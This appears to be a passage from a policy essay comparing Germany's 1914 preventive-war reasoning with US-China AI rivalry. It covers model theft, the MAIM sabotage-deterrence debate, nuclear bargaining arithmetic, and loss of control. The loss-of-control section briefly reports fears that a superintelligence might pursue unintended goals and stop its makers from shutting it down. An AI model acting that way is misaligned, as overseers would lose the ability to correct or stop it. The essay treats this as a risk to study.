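A country that falls behind in AI can also steal its rival's trained model, which is a set of files, whereas Germany could not copy Russia's population or territory. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, estimated in April 2025 that China was about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal an American model. Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to follow closely and then make better use of the technology. A government with that plan would want American research to continue so that it could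 copy the results.

Oscar Delaney points out in the IAPS review of the debate that China has fewer advanced chips, so it might not be competitive even if it stole American models. Better security could also make theft impossible. American companies have good reasons to protect their models, but a Chinese government that could no longer steal them would have more reason to fear being left behind.

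### Sabotage as a substitute for war

Germany could not delay Russia's railways by force without starting a European war, but a state that wants to delay a rival's AI could hack a training run, cut a data centre's cables or power supply, kill researchers, or fire missiles at buildings.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use these options as the basis for a system of deterrence that they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it, so they will sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every state expects this, none should try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and Khoja compare the sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

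Some proponents of AI deterrence believe that states will be tempted to sabotage each other's AI projects with or without rules, and that rules would make this less dangerous. Governments would say in advance which activities they would not tolerate, above all an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without humans. They would start with mild sabotage and escalate only if the rival continued. They would also avoid hardening their own data centres too heavily, and would let others verify their activities.

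Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that this would work. As Mazarr restates their case, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state would also lose about as much by stopping its own project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue. They fear that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

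Wildeford and Delaney find that the proposal lacks most of the features that made nuclear deterrence work. The table lists their main objections beside the replies from Hendrycks and Khoja.

| Objection | Reply |
| --- | --- |
| AI advances in small steps, and none of them is as unmistakable as a missile launch. | Fully automated AI research is a usable threshold, and vague threats can also deter. |
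| A rival may not see a project or understand how dangerous it is. | Intelligence agencies already watch, and inspections could show them more. |
| The victim may not know who attacked. | The risk of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody can identify the saboteur. |
| Sabotage may fail, because companies can rebuild or train their models elsewhere. | Moving or protecting a project costs time and money, which slows it down. |
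| The victim might retaliate, perhaps with nuclear weapons. | The race itself creates this danger, and agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. |

Hendrycks and Khoja are convincing about identification, because a saboteur can stop a project without taking credit, but less so about retaliation. They are right that a race could lead to war without any doctrine of sabotage, but officials who have prepared to attack at a certain point may find it harder to hold back when a rival seems to reach it. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

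Bethmann also supported a limited use of force in the hope that it would stay limited. The conflict spread because Russia cared more about Serbia than he had expected. A Chinese leader who ordered the sabotage of an American data centre would likewise have to guess how much the United States cared about it.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that stable deterrence needs a clearly communicated limit and a credible commitment to respond, and he thinks the proposal does not yet provide either. He also thinks an intelligence recursion could be over in days or weeks, before a rival had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts expect it to take months or years. *Against racing to AGI* is more favourable to deterrence but treats it as a way to slow AI rather than stop it permanently. It also warns that if companies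 protected their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, missile strikes would be the only threat left.

In the IAPS review, Delaney estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence project to take away nearly all its power. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it would use cyberattacks or other force to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. These estimates imply about a 25 per cent chance that deterrence works, as Hendrycks and colleagues want, and about a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. Delaney's figures are guesses, but if they are right, the dangerous outcome is not much less likely than successful deterrence.

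Some proposals avoid attacking the rival. Mazarr would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each improved its intelligence gathering, kept investing in AI, and made its infrastructure harder to cripple. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience, so that the United States could counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces whoever wins the race. Both proposals resemble Ferguson's argument that a better-armed Germany might have felt safe enough to avoid war.

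### The bargaining rule with nuclear costs

The bargaining rule sets the fall in the weaker side's position against the costs of war to both sides. For 1914 it was reasonable to assume that a war would cost about the same whenever it came. AGI might change the costs as well as the balance of power, so the rule needs separate costs for the two dates. War now is attractive to the weaker side when

fall in its share > its own costs now + its rival's costs in a later war.

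The rival should concede a great deal to avoid a later war if that war would destroy its cities, but it has little reason to concede anything if AGI has made it safe from retaliation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the weaker state holds 50 of the 100 points in dispute today and would hold only 5 once its rival had AGI, a fall of 45. Each side would lose 500 points in a nuclear war, five times the value of everything in dispute. If the weaker state made a limited attack on data centres, it would lose 5 points directly and face a one-in-twenty chance of nuclear war, which adds 25, for a total expected loss of 30. The table shows how far the state's share would have to fall to make each kind of attack attractive.

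| | Rival still vulnerable to nuclear weapons later | AGI has made the rival safe from them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain nuclear war now | More than 1,000 | More than 500 |
| Limited attack, with a one-in-twenty chance of nuclear war | More than 530 | More than 30 |

No state can lose more than 100 points, so on these numbers it never makes sense to start a war that is certain to go nuclear. The limited attack makes sense only if AGI would remove the rival's vulnerability. The case for attacking may therefore depend more on whether Fearon is right about submarines and missile defence than on how much richer or better armed AGI would make its owner.

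The result also depends on how likely the attacker thinks success and nuclear war are. With losses of this size, the attack stops being worthwhile once the chance of nuclear war exceeds 8 per cent. At 5 per cent, it is worthwhile only if it has better than a two-in-three chance of stopping the project, and many of the objections to sabotage are reasons to doubt that it does. A leader willing to run the one-in-three risk that two scholars attributed to Kennedy would have to think nuclear war only slightly worse than losing everything in dispute.

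As in the 1914 example, the two states might not reach a settlement even if they could, because the rival could make harsh demands despite still being vulnerable, gambling that the weaker state would give in first.

### Which state is declining

The Russian army expansion that worried Germany was a government programme, and the tsar could have cancelled it. Private companies build America's most advanced AI, so a president who wanted to reassure China might first need to gain control of them. Hendrycks and Khoja say most of the leading companies plan to automate AI research. A rival could read those plans as American policy even if no official had approved them.

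Private ownership can also make AI seem less threatening. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could effectively control and use AGI developed by an American company. These doubts would weaken the motive to attack, but they could disappear quickly if the government took over the project. Beijing might see a takeover meant to improve safety as preparation for domination.

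Russia was fairly clearly gaining on Germany in 1914, though Warburg disagreed. It is harder to tell which country is gaining when both are improving their AI. The United States may have better models while China puts AI to use faster, and each government may think its own strength matters more. Mazarr reports that American officials expect to stay ahead, while Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which applying AI matters as much as building the best models. If both governments remain this confident, neither has much reason for a preventive war.

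Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States and China are in an all-out race. The United States has let Nvidia, an American company, sell some of its powerful H200 chips to China, which a government in such a race would be unlikely to do. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was created and promoted almost entirely by people connected with the United States. Some of them probably believe it, but much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that benefit from the story. German generals had a similar reason to exaggerate the Russian threat when they wanted more troops.

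Russia may be closer to Germany's position than China is. It has a large nuclear arsenal but little prospect of catching up in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in this position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Delaney agrees that Russia may have more reason than China to attack. A policy designed to reassure only China could therefore leave out Russia, whose government may have the clearest sense of decline.

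### Losing control of AI

A larger Russian army threatened Germany and Austria-Hungary but posed no comparable danger to Russia itself, whereas superintelligence could endanger the country that built it. Rendall and colleagues fear that such an AI might pursue goals its makers never intended and stop them from turning it off. In the 2023 survey they cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

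This shared danger gives rivals a reason to cooperate that Germany and Russia did not have, because no country benefits if another loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think a state that learned how to keep advanced AI safe would have an incentive to share the method. They point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. They expect joint safety research to be easier than a treaty limiting AI, which would require intrusive inspection and might fail once better algorithms let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware.

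The commitment problem is also easier in one respect. Russia would have given up a real advantage by slowing its military buildup, whereas a government that believed superintelligence might escape its control would protect itself by slowing down. Its rival would therefore have more reason to trust a promise to do so.

But the same danger can be a reason to attack. Proof that a rival was peaceful might reassure a state that feared only domination, but not one that feared an accident, because a well-meaning government could also lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even the allies of a country that let AI design its own successors would have good reason to be alarmed. Signs of restraint, such as promises not to attack or officials with a peaceful record, would do little to calm this fear, so the state watching would need evidence that the project was safe.

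The fear of losing a race may also outweigh the fear of an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Whether the shared danger leads to agreement therefore depends on which fear is stronger. Leaders who think their rival is careless may decide they have to win.

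### When a government might still attack

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that AGI would cause a preventive war:

- Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders without any experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction.
- An attack might not work. Cyberattacks may not be enough to eliminate an AI programme, and the more reliable method, striking data centres, would mean attacking a nuclear power.
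- AI research looks harmless. It is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war to stop a rival from doing something so ordinary.

The German General Staff had no comparable reason to hesitate about Russia, because German leaders understood what an army was for and Germany had fought large wars within living memory.

Rendall and colleagues still think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's leading AIs were evidently going through an intelligence explosion, the rapid self-improvement that Hendrycks and Khoja call a recursion. Rendall and colleagues also worry that an AI race could turn the existing dispute over Taiwan into a war.

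A state that believes it is falling behind might also make war more likely without deciding to attack. Rendall and colleagues note that the Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as "dead hand", to launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders. Several governments have recently given assurances that people will stay in charge of nuclear weapons, but a weaker power that feared a sudden strike might be tempted to let AI decide whether to launch. A false alarm could then start a war without any leader choosing it.

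Two of their reasons for doubt would become weaker as AI improved. A visible intelligence explosion would make superintelligence hard to dismiss as science fiction, and AI research would no longer look harmless. The difficulty and danger of attacking a nuclear power would remain a reason for doubt, unless the threatened government believed that its rival's AI was about to make the government's own nuclear weapons useless.
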